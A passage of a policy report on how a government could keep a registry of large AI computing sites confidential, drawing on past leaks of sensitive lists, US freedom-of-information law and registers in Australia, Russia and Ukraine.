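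The chairman had considered the study unclassified because it drew on public sources. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General says that combining public information can produce something sensitive or even secret. Officials call it classification by compilation when they treat a collection as secret even though no single item in it is. Nobody at the commission had the authority to make that decision, and nobody had trained the staff to ask for one. The commission's rules were meant for documents that companies submitted, and barely covered studies written by its own staff, which can be much more useful to an attacker than the documents they draw on.

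Some officials were reluctant to classify the study because they could not then have shown it to most power companies. The inspector general pointed out that the government could already give company staff security clearances. He also confirmed that there seemed to be no penalty for former officials who leaked sensitive but unclassified material. A custodian who relies on the threat of dismissal therefore has little power to stop leaks by former staff.

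Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the study. The people who planned to attack substations around Baltimore in 2023 used open-source maps. After the inspector general's warning, the commission traced who held copies, locked the material in a restricted room and revised its training. It also began writing guidance on which of its own documents needed to be classified.

### Hospital coordinates in Syria

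In 2014 the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA) set up a scheme in Syria to keep armed forces from hitting hospitals, schools and other aid sites by mistake, a practice called deconfliction. Aid organisations could volunteer the coordinates of their buildings, and OCHA passed them to the American-led coalition, Turkey and Russia. Russia was fighting on the side of the Syrian government, and OCHA expected it to pass the information on to the government. OCHA deliberately gave its list to a party to the war, whereas the lists in the other cases reached people by accident or against the rules.

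After several listed sites were attacked in 2019, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a Board of Inquiry. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces much of the official summary of the inquiry. OCHA had emailed Russia accurate coordinates for health centres in Kafr Nabutha (March 2018) and Rakaya Sijneh (January 2019) and for a child protection centre in Ariha (September 2018). Attacks damaged all three between May and July 2019.

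According to UN News (2020), the Board thought it "highly probable" that Syrian government forces had attacked the Rakaya centre, and "plausible" that the government and its allies were responsible at Kafr Nabutha. It could not visit any of the sites because Syria did not answer its requests, and it made no legal findings. It also could not establish whether Syria had received the coordinates. The published findings therefore cover where the list was sent and who probably carried out the attacks, but not whether the attackers used it to choose targets.

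In two of the seven incidents, the attackers apparently did not need the list. The Board set aside the damage to a hospital in As-Suqylabiyah because the hospital was neither on the list nor supported by the UN. It thought armed opposition groups or an extremist organisation had probably fired on the Nayrab refugee camp. OCHA had sent the camp's details to the coalition and Turkey, but the Board had no sign that those groups ever received them. Timing is also poor evidence of misuse. Kafr Nabutha had been on the list for 14 months when it was attacked during a wider offensive, though a planner could have kept the coordinates until the offensive began.

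A fair test would compare similar hospitals on and off the list, but the Board investigated only individual incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers hit 20 of 100 listed hospitals and 10 of 100 unlisted ones in the same period. The list might have guided the attackers, or the hospitals in most danger might have been the most likely to register. If attackers had hit 10 in each group, the list would probably have done little to endanger or protect hospitals.

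Critics thought the Board was too timid, for different reasons. Physicians for Human Rights, which has confirmed 595 attacks on at least 350 health facilities between March 2011 and February 2020, said the Board had ignored a deliberate Syrian and Russian strategy of bombing hospitals. Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem* (2020) also emphasized the offensive by Syrian and Russian forces. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre asked why hospitals were attacked after the UN had received their locations. The Daily Star's *UN refrains from blaming Russia for Syria attacks* notes that a 2019 New York Times investigation directly implicated Russia in attacks on hospitals. This does not show how the attackers found the buildings.

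Until September 2019, OCHA forwarded whatever coordinates it received, did not always send them to the same parties and did not consistently obtain receipts. It then began to map each location, ask the organisation to confirm it and request an acknowledgement from each recipient. Organisations could also choose which parties would receive their details. The Board recommended that OCHA notify every party directly, including the Syrian government, unless the organisation objected for security reasons. Guterres called the choice of recipients complex. In 2021 he asked a panel of three experts to advise on the scheme, according to the United Nations' *Independent Senior Advisory Panel on Humanitarian Deconfliction in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2021).

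### Iran's accusation against the nuclear agency

An international custodian may also face accusations it cannot disprove. In June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists, citing Israeli documents they said they had obtained. They also complained that a critical report by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel a pretext for attacking. Grossi replied that nobody could seriously believe a report had started the war, and that the report contained little new information.

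His reply is a reasonable defense of the report, but it does not address the alleged leak. No public inquiry has tested that allegation, and Iran had an obvious motive to blame the agency. Israel also has its own intelligence services, so an attack on a site or scientist known to the IAEA does not show that the information came from the agency. Even so, the quarrel contributed to the Iranian parliament's vote that month to suspend cooperation with the IAEA.

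The alleged leak of names would matter more than a leak of addresses, because the locations of Iran's main enrichment plants were already public. The names of the people who run a site are harder to find in public sources, and people are harder to protect than a fenced site. The custodian of a compute registry could ask for an office's contact details instead of engineers' names.

### Which failures a compute registry could repeat

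These cases are evidence of what can go wrong with confidential lists, but they cannot show how often such lists leak. They are on record because something went wrong and became public, and nobody has counted the lists that stayed secret or that spies copied unnoticed. No inquiry has proved that a list guided an attack in any of these cases.

| List | What escaped | Known harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
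| US nuclear declaration, 2009 | The whole document, to anyone online | None that officials saw, but no formal assessment | Explicit ban on printing; labels on every page; training |
| US chemical security files, 2024 | Possible access; no evidence of copying | None known | System taken offline; companies and individuals warned |
| US substation study, 2014 | Main conclusion, through the press; copies held outside the commission | None known | Copies secured; training; guidance on classification |
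| Syrian aid sites, 2018–19 | Accurate coordinates, sent to Russia on purpose | Attacks on listed sites; no proof that attackers used the list | Coordinates checked; receipts requested |
| Iranian information held by the IAEA, 2025 | Disputed | Alleged help to Israel, unproven; cooperation suspended | Agency rejected the charge that its report caused the war |

The risk of accidental publication applies almost unchanged to a registry of large AI computing sites. The American draft rule of 2024 had companies send their quarterly notices by ordinary email, and many people would handle a registry that several agencies or a legislature could consult. The people who made the worst mistakes in 2009 meant no harm and had not seen such a document before. A confusing label was enough to mislead them, which a custodian can prevent with little effort.

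The substation study suggests that a government's own analysis of a registry could be more dangerous than any single declaration in it. A regulator would naturally ask its staff which clusters matter most to the country's AI industry, or which ones depend on the same power supply. If the rules protect only what companies submit, they might not cover the answer. The custodian would also want to show the analysis to operators, as the energy regulator did, so keeping it entirely secret would defeat much of its purpose.

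The chemical case is the most relevant to a registry that holds security plans, because operators could not start changing their defences until they learned of the breach.

The Syrian case is directly relevant to the idea that rival states might reassure each other by exchanging lists of clusters, though it has little bearing on a domestic registry that no foreign state sees. Russia received the coordinates under a scheme meant to protect the sites, and OCHA could not establish what Russia did with them or whether it passed them on. If two governments exchanged lists of clusters and a listed site was then attacked, they would also struggle to establish whether the list had been used, even if the attacker had found the site on a public map. An honest custodian in the IAEA's position would have trouble proving its innocence unless it had kept a record of everyone who opened the entry.

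## Laws that can keep a registry confidential in the United States

An attacker could lawfully obtain a registry through a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The requester need not be American or give a reason, and the agency must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Several laws could prevent release, but most protect only some of the fields in a registry. The law that seems best suited to this purpose probably does not cover information that the government requires companies to supply.

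### How a request would proceed

Suppose BIS had completed its reporting rule and a journalist asked for the location, capacity and owner of every declared cluster. BIS would have 20 working days to answer, or 30 in unusual circumstances, although agencies often take far longer. If a company had marked its report as commercially confidential, BIS would first have to notify the company and consider its objections. Officials would then have to black out the exempt parts of each record and release whatever they could reasonably separate, rather than withhold a whole file because one field is sensitive.

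Since Congress changed the law in 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm the interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. If BIS refused, the journalist could appeal within the department and then sue. The judge would decide the question afresh, could read the disputed records in private and would expect the agency to justify what it had removed. The exemptions don't let an agency withhold records from Congress, whose officials sent the nuclear declaration to be printed in 2009.

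FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained, so a registry that collects less has less to disclose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the records that cloud companies could keep about their customers from the reports they send to authorities. The companies already collect much of this information for billing. If a cloud company kept a customer's name and usage figures until an inspector needed them, a journalist could not obtain them under FOIA. Once the inspector took a copy back to the office, that copy would become an agency record.

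### Commercial secrets

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from outside the government. The leading case is Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of all shops that accepted food stamps, and the amount each shop took in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses but withheld the amounts.

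For decades, lower courts had usually asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the minority, would also have required the agency to show that release would cause genuine harm to the owner's interests.

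Most chip counts and tenants' names would pass the majority's test, because operators keep them private and BIS had promised confidentiality. An address on the operator's website or a capacity figure in a press release would not pass. A request for a compute registry might therefore end much as the newspaper's did, with the addresses released and the figures withheld. An operator that had kept a whole site secret would have a good claim to have its address withheld too, which helps because secrecy protects such sites most.

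The 2016 law has brought back part of the harm test. In Seife v. Food and Drug Administration (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that an agency relying on Exemption 4 must show foreseeable harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. A custodian could easily show how rivals could use a company's chip counts. The danger of sabotage or a missile strike fits the exemption less well, because the exemption protects business interests.

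FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act does require secrecy for commercial secrets, by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

### Records that could endanger people

Exemption 7(F) of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold records compiled for law enforcement if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington applied it to maps of the areas that would flood if two dams on the Mexican border failed. The court accepted that preventing attacks on the dams was a law-enforcement purpose.

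That decision would help a custodian only if the registry had a similar purpose. A custodian could fairly argue that a registry for checking compliance with legal limits on AI training is a law-enforcement record. The argument would be weaker for a survey of industry, such as the one BIS began with. The exemption also protects only people, not property. A custodian could argue that an attack might kill guards or technicians, but could not rely on the loss of chips or the theft of a model.

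### Why an agency needs a specific statute

Glen Scott Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, asked the Navy for its data and maps on explosives storage at Indian Island, a local naval base, to learn how far an explosion there might reach. The Navy refused because it said the maps could help someone attack the base. It had not classified the maps, so it relied on Exemption 2, which covers an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". For thirty years, lower courts had stretched those words to protect internal documents that might help people break the law.

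In Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011), the Supreme Court rejected that reading by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the exemption covers matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, and that maps of explosives have nothing to do with them. She accepted that the Navy had a real interest in security, and suggested classifying the information, using the law-enforcement exemption or asking Congress for a new law. Within the year, Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to withhold security information about the department's critical infrastructure, including the safeguarding of explosives, after weighing in writing the public interest in disclosure.

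After Milner, an agency cannot keep a registry secret just because it might help a saboteur. Each field has to fall under a particular exemption. The Pentagon's new law covers only military information, so it does not help the Commerce Department.

A statute like the Pentagon's keeps records confidential through Exemption 3, which covers records that another law requires an agency to withhold, or allows it to withhold under set criteria. Any such law that Congress has passed since late October 2009 must also expressly cite Exemption 3, so a new law that only called a registry "confidential" would not be enough.

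A statute's wording can also limit whose submissions it protects. In the Argus Leader case, the Agriculture Department first relied on a statute protecting what shops submit to the food-stamp programme, before the case came to be about commercial secrets. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the statute did not apply, because the sales figures came from payment processors and not from the shops. A compute registry could have the same problem if the law protected only operators' declarations, because its custodian might combine them with reports from landlords, satellite estimates and its own staff's analysis.

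### Classification

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009 and which a later president can amend or replace without Congress. An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
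3. The information falls into a listed category, such as military plans or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure that matters to national security.
4. The official can describe damage to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The condition of ownership or control only partly fits a registry of private buildings. "Control" means an agency's authority to regulate access to the information. The Commerce Department could regulate access to its own copy of a declaration and to any list it produced from the declarations, but not to the operator's files. The operator could still publish its site's address, chip count and tenant, unless a contract or another law prohibited it.

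Many entries would not qualify for classification individually, because the facts in them are already public. The order still lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

There is a reasonable case that this rule would cover a complete list of clusters. Nobody outside government can be sure which large sites Epoch AI's hub has missed. An official list would show that the sites on it, and no others, passed the threshold. That fact would be valuable to an armed force, and no single permit or press release reveals it. The case would be much weaker for a list of the ten best-known sites, which anyone could draw up.

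Classification by compilation can make a registry classified as a whole even though its individual entries are not. If an agency says whether one named building is in the registry, other requesters can ask about other buildings and rebuild the list. If it refuses, it has to argue that even a single answer reveals part of the secret relationship among the entries. That argument is harder to defend when the operator advertises the building. A custodian would be safer with a statute that also protects individual entries.

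The government already keeps a classified list of important civilian sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a 2007 law required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to maintain a general database of vital assets and a separate classified list of those whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. In May 2021, the classified list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the highest category.

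As this precedent shows, a secret list can still be inaccurate. An early version of the database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations separately. DHS later tightened the criteria, but some states stopped nominating sites, and officials told government auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use. Requiring every site above a numerical threshold to declare itself would avoid much of this confusion.

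Classification also limits who can use a registry, which is why some officials were reluctant to classify the substation study. A state inspector without a security clearance could not read a classified entry. A regulator that wanted to fine an operator in open court would struggle to use the entry as evidence.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies voluntarily give the government about their infrastructure, under the label Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). Companies own much of the country's infrastructure, and before the Act many feared that anything they told the government about their weaknesses would be released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or in a lawsuit.

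A company sends the information to DHS with a written statement that it expects protection under the Act. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure and must not be customarily public. Staff of CISA's PCII programme check that the submission qualifies and mark it with the label and a tracking number. Officials may read it only if they have had training, need it for a homeland security task and meet the programme's other conditions for access.

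PCII is exempt from FOIA, and from state and local records laws when DHS shares it with a state or city. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor anyone else may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. DHS's rules also forbid agencies to use it for unrelated regulation. The government may still use it to investigate or prosecute crimes and may give it to Congress. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

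The main obstacle for a compute registry is that the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects only voluntary submissions. A submission is voluntary only if the agency has not used legal power to compel it. A compulsory registry would therefore almost certainly fall outside the Act's protection, while a voluntary one would miss the operators with the most to hide. An operator might voluntarily send the Department of Homeland Security a copy of what it had been forced to tell the Commerce Department, but the protection would not extend to Commerce's copy. The Act leaves agencies free to obtain the same information under other laws.

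Even if PCII protection covered compulsory declarations, a regulator who learned from the registry that a company had broken a limit on AI training could not use the entry directly in a civil case without the company's consent.

PCII would suit security plans much better. A government could compel operators to declare basic facts such as address, capacity and operator, and invite them to discuss guards, fences and weak points separately with DHS. The most dangerous information would then have strong protection and would not have to be in the registry.

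Congress has sometimes protected compulsory reports too. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies to tell CISA about serious cyber incidents. It exempts their reports from FOIA and state records laws, and it restricts regulators from using the reports to penalise the companies that file them. The chemical security programme had its own category of protected information, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which covered the plans that high-risk plants had to submit.

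### Critical electric infrastructure information

In the electricity industry, a 2015 law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Secretary of Energy designate information, including compulsory submissions, as critical electric infrastructure information. Each designation lasts up to five years and is renewable. Designated information is exempt from FOIA, and state and local authorities may not release it under their own laws. The commission must have sanctions for staff who knowingly disclose it without authorization.

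The category covers only those parts of the bulk power system (the large generators and high-voltage lines that keep the grid running) whose loss would harm national security, the economy or public health and safety. A data centre is a customer of that system, so its computing halls would not qualify, though a major substation that feeds several data centres might.

The commission's related rules for energy infrastructure also do not protect information that "simply gives the general location" of a site. They protect engineering details and weaknesses, on the assumption that people can find the buildings. A custodian that wanted to know which clusters depend on the same substation could leave that information with the Energy Department, where this category would protect it, instead of putting it in the registry.

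### The Defense Production Act

The reports under Executive Order 14110 were based on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to administer the Act. Subsection (d) keeps that information confidential if the President considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The President can lift the protection by finding that secrecy would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully violates the subsection faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

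Of the existing laws, section 705(d) fits a compute registry best. It covers compulsory reports and can cover a whole report, including an address that would not pass the test for commercial secrets. It predates the 2009 rule that requires laws to name Exemption 3, so it does not have to name it.

Section 705's confidentiality protection covers only information "obtained under this section", so a staff study that drew on other sources might be only partly covered. The subsection does not expressly override state records laws, which would matter if BIS shared entries with state officials. The government may use section 705 only to administer the Defense Production Act, which mainly concerns securing supplies for national defence, so a registry meant to enforce safety limits on AI would probably need another legal basis.

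The power to demand information is also temporary. Most of the Act has an expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) does not include section 705 among the exceptions. Its *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress moved the date from January to September 2026. A stopgap funding law then moved it to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025.

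During a lapse, BIS could not compel new reports. It is less clear whether section 705(d) would still protect the old ones, and a requester could sue during the lapse to test this. A 2003 federal appeals court decision favours the government. It let the Commerce Department withhold export licence applications although the statute protecting them had expired, because the President had kept the export rules in force under emergency powers and Congress had later renewed the statute. A custodian could not count on the same outcome for the Defense Production Act. If the protection failed, Exemption 4 would still cover most chip counts and tenants, but not well-known addresses.

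A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for disclosure to $100,000. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

### Comparing the protections

The table compares how the protections would apply to a registry. It includes the ordinary rule for commercial secrets because that rule applies if no other protection does.

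| Protection | Covers compulsory data? | Overrides state records laws? | Usable for enforcement? | Penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Yes, for the government's own copies and compilations | In effect, since federal rules decide who may hold a copy | Yes, but hard to use in open court | Loss of clearance or job; prison in serious cases |
| PCII | Almost certainly not | Yes, for copies that DHS shares | Criminal cases only, unless the company consents | Fine, up to a year in prison, dismissal |
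| Critical electric infrastructure information | Yes, but only about the bulk power system | Yes | Yes | Sanctions by the agency |
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Yes | Not expressly | Mainly to administer that Act | Fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison |
| Commercial secrets (Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act) | Yes, if the company keeps the information private | No | Yes | Fine, up to a year in prison, dismissal |

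No law in the table gives a regulator everything it would want. A government that plans to keep a registry for decades would do better to pass a law for the purpose. The law would have to name Exemption 3, protect the custodian's own analysis as well as the declarations, and bind any state that received a copy. It should also keep old entries confidential after the duty to report ends. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a partial model, because it names Exemption 3 and protects licence applications, which companies must submit to export controlled goods.

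### What local permits reveal regardless

None of these protections would remove a data centre from local records. Counties and states create their own planning files, and state law governs who may read them. PCII, for example, protects the copy of a registry entry that DHS shares with a county, but not a permit application that the county already holds, even if it gives the same address.

The Clean Air Act requires some of these records to be public. Emissions data cannot be withheld as a trade secret, and the operating permits of major sources of pollution must be open to the public. Congress would have to amend environmental law to hide the generator figures that help outsiders estimate a site's size.

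### Whether data centres are critical infrastructure

PCII and many federal security services are meant for critical infrastructure, and sources disagree about whether data centres qualify. New America, a think tank, states that National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden signed in April 2024, designated data centres as a critical part of American infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) states that the industry has no designation under the memorandum.

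The second account is right about the formal categories. The memorandum names 16 sectors, listed in Crowell's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*, and data centres are not one of them. They fall under other sectors, chiefly information technology and communications. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery described them as components of those two sectors when he testified to a House subcommittee in April 2026 (Montgomery 2026). New America's statement is true only in the looser sense that many data centres belong to sectors on the list.

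A site's legal status depends on the effects of losing it as well as on its sector. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A cloud site that runs hospitals and banks could meet that definition today. A cluster that only trains new models might not, since its destruction would badly hurt its owner but interrupt few services. The largest entries in a registry of frontier clusters could therefore be among the hardest to classify as critical.

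Several groups want a separate critical infrastructure sector for AI or its data centres. The American Security Project proposes making AI data centres the seventeenth sector, with minimum standards for physical and cyber security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the sector to cover the whole AI industry, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Designation would give the industry access to federal services, tools and resources (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

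Sector status would also bring reporting duties. Under CISA's draft rules for the 2022 cyber incident law, companies that meet certain tests in the 16 sectors would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. The draft covers more than 300,000 organisations, and large data centre operators may already be among them through the information technology sector. A new sector would make clear who has to report.

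Critical infrastructure sector status would not make a compute registry confidential, since no FOIA exemption applies to a record merely because it concerns critical infrastructure, as *Milner v. Department of the Navy* illustrates. Sector status would not create a registry either, because it does not oblige companies to declare their sites. The closest thing in the 2024 memorandum is a list of systemically important entities, which CISA was to draw up with other agencies. According to *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, the government will not publish the list, and companies on it can expect priority for help and probably more regulation. The list is of organisations, so it would not necessarily show where their computers are.

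Parts of this system are also changing. In March 2025 DHS ended the arrangements under which companies and officials had held confidential talks about infrastructure since 2006, and President Trump told his staff to review federal infrastructure policy, including the memorandum. By March 2026 the administration had published no replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service, although it was reportedly considering one. The PCII law remains in force because Congress passed it, but companies have lost a setting in which they might have offered such information. ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026) cites an expert who said that Washington tends to call things critical without building the means to protect them. The warning is fair, since CISA is losing staff and money.

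### Recent reporting bills

The most relevant bill in Congress would make reports public instead of keeping them confidential. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, which House Democrats introduced in June 2026, and its Senate version, S. 4727. Operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts would have to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would post the reports online, except for confidential commercial information, and could fine operators who failed to file. A 2024 bill on the same subject proposed only voluntary reports.

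The exception for commercial information would probably protect chip counts and tenants' names but not the addresses of known sites. The bill has no clause that overrides state law, so states could continue to demand and publish more information.

The bill's threshold of 50 megawatts corresponds to about 30,000 H100s on the assumptions of the earlier calculation, less than a third of Biden's interim threshold. The bill would therefore cover every site likely to appear in a registry of frontier clusters, along with many smaller ones. If it passed, a confidential registry would add less risk, because the public reports would already identify most of the registered sites.

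The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles the government's energy statistics, can already require companies to report. The confidentiality of a data centre survey would depend on which law the EIA used to collect it. If the EIA used its ordinary powers, FOIA's exemptions would apply, and it would have to share company-level data with other federal agencies that asked for it for official use. If it used the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, it could use the answers only for statistics, and an employee who disclosed them would face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. This is the strongest promise of confidentiality the EIA can make to operators, but it would prevent regulators from using the answers to check whether an operator had broken a rule.

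Companies may resist disclosure before confidentiality is tested, as happened when the EIA tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in early 2024. The agency used an emergency procedure to make the survey compulsory, and an industry group and a mining company sued. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and start again with public consultation.

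States can exempt reports from their own public records laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and it exempts those reports from the California Public Records Act. The act does not require a list of computing sites, but a state that wanted one could copy the exemption. A state exemption would not bind federal agencies, so if California passed a report to one, FOIA would apply to the federal copy and the agency would need a federal exemption to withhold it.

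## Registers open only to those who need them

A law such as section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act can keep a registry from the public, but it does not specify which officials may read it. Under need-to-know access, an official sees only the entries and fields that a stated task requires. Australia has applied a version of this rule to a register of important infrastructure since 2018. Russia launched a non-public register of data centres in 2026, Ukraine has begun to withhold parts of registers that anyone could once search, and Britain is preparing to require data centres to report to a regulator.

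### Australia's closed register

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires companies that run power networks, ports, hospitals and similar assets to register them with the Department of Home Affairs. Data storage and processing assets must also be registered. The department's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre keeps the register. *Registering a Critical Infrastructure Asset* (Department of Home Affairs, 2025) explains that section 22 requires the head of the department to ensure the register is not made public. Anyone who discloses an entry without authority may be committing a crime.

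Operators must declare the asset's location, the area it serves, the company that runs it, where that company is incorporated, and the chief executive's name and citizenship. Investors who hold at least 10 per cent, or who can influence the asset in other ways, must declare their stake and who controls them. Both have 30 days to report a change.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Critical Infrastructure Asset Registration Form Guidance* (2025) requires operators to state who owns an asset and where it is, but lets them answer "N/A" when asked to describe the asset, including its capacity, or to give its main types of customer. These optional fields are among those that would matter most in a compute registry.

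Officials enter the locations into a model that shows which assets a cyclone or other hazard would affect, so that they can warn the operators in its path. Such warnings could prevent enough harm that a registry reduces risk overall. Officials also use the register to find suppliers on which several assets depend. That analysis is more dangerous than any single entry, for the same reason that the American study of substations was.

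In the examples given in *Protected Information* (2025), a guide from the security centre CISC, access depends more on the reader's purpose than on rank. An operator may tell a construction company where an underground cable runs so that diggers do not cut it. The department may brief a state's police and emergency minister during a natural disaster. But a law firm may not have the list of declared assets to look for clients, and a university may not use the list of the most significant banking systems to design a course. A state employment minister may not have operators' incident response plans to forecast the demand for skills, although ministers can see similar material in an emergency.

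The operator often has to judge the purpose of a disclosure itself. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 because companies had found them hard to follow. An operator may now share protected information to keep an asset running or to reduce a risk to it, and the guide expects it to take legal advice. The registration form's guidance treats everything in a registration as protected, but the amended Act covers only commercial secrets and information whose disclosure could do harm. It may therefore be unclear to an operator whether it can confirm its address to a caller, even if the address is on its own website.

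The register may also miss the sites that matter most for AI. *Taking stock of the SOCI Act*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, explains that a data asset qualifies only if its operator uses it wholly or mainly to store or process business-critical data for certain kinds of customer. A cluster that a developer uses only to train its own models may not meet that test.

### Russia's voluntary register

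Russia's law on data centres, signed in July 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires the Ministry of Digital Development to keep a register and lets the government decide what goes into it and who may read it, according to Pepeliaev Group, a Russian law firm. The government set the rules in Resolution 1932 of 28 November 2025. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that operators join voluntarily, that joining brings no tax relief or other state support, and that the contents are not public.

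Operators have nonetheless publicised their own entries. RTK-TsOD, part of the state telecoms company Rostelecom, announced that its flagship Moscow site was on the list, gave the number of server racks and described its backup systems. It hopes to register all 26 of its sites. CNews' *Дата-центры «Росатома» «Москва-2» и Xelent включены в реестр ЦОД Минцифры* reports a similar announcement about two data centres owned by the nuclear company Rosatom. The ministry can keep the registry secret, but these companies have a commercial reason to describe their entries, which serve as official certificates of quality to show customers.

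Since August 2026 the ministry has sorted data centres into four classes, A to D. A class A site must keep working when any one part of its main engineering systems fails. Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, reports that the classes differ in their backup systems, buildings and communications lines, and also in physical protection, which the international classification leaves out. An operator that advertises its class therefore tells outsiders roughly which security standard it claims to meet.

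Keeping the register secret could do little to protect the sites that Ukraine struck in October, because journalists could already find the large ones in open data. No one has publicly confirmed that the struck sites were in the register. At most, secrecy could have kept technical details from an attacker, such as how well a site would cope with damage, and only if the operator had not already advertised them.

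After the strikes, the ministry approved recommendations for physically protecting data centres, according to a Kommersant report of 25 October cited by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The recommendations are to make data centres harder to see from the air, surround them with layers of protection and put the most important new ones underground. These measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 per cent. The ministry also proposed a coordination centre through which operators could reach the emergency services and the armed forces. The centre would need a current list of sites and contacts, which a voluntary register cannot guarantee.

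The recommendations divide critical data centres into three groups, separate from classes A to D. The highest group, K1, contains sites where damage would disrupt government work for at least an hour. The ministry needs this ranking to decide which sites to protect first, but an enemy could use a leaked copy to choose targets. If the ministry keeps the ranking, it should store the list of K1 sites separately from the ordinary register and give far fewer people access to it.

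### Ukraine's missing addresses

Ukraine had the opposite problem, since its property and land registers were open when Russia invaded. Anyone could search them for arms manufacturers' factories and warehouses. A law of August 2025 required the government to work out how to limit access, and the digital ministry drafted a resolution. In a note explaining the draft, the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, warns that Russia could combine the addresses with other open data to plan strikes and sabotage. He adds that search tools and programming interfaces, which let software query a register automatically, make it much easier to collect entries in bulk.

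The draft would hide the addresses of everyone's property, including homes. Fedorov argues that if a register withheld only the addresses of defence companies, each missing address would identify a defence company, just as the blurred patches on Yandex's maps gave away what they covered. Authorised officials and the owners would keep what the draft calls special access. Everyone else would have general access, without addresses, land parcel numbers or the ability to search by them.

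Ukrainian law allows such a restriction only if it serves an interest such as national security, disclosure could substantially harm that interest, and the harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing. Fedorov argues that the draft meets this test during martial law and that the information can be made public again once the country is safer. But his description of the draft as narrowly targeted is hard to defend, because it hides everyone's address. It also removes a way for journalists to find out what officials own. The same rule would do less harm in a compute registry, because a custodian could treat all of a few dozen entries alike without affecting anyone's home.

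It is unclear whether the government adopted the draft in this form. A separate decision, prepared by the defence ministry, took the narrower approach. Ukrinform's *Government restricts access to defense industry data in public registries* reports Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko's assurance that it applies only to defence manufacturers and only during martial law. The decision hides their locations and production capacities from public aggregators, the websites that gather data from several registers. Such a rule withholds less information from the public, but it runs the risk that Fedorov described, unless the aggregators are already missing so much other data that a gap would go unnoticed.

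### What British operators must declare

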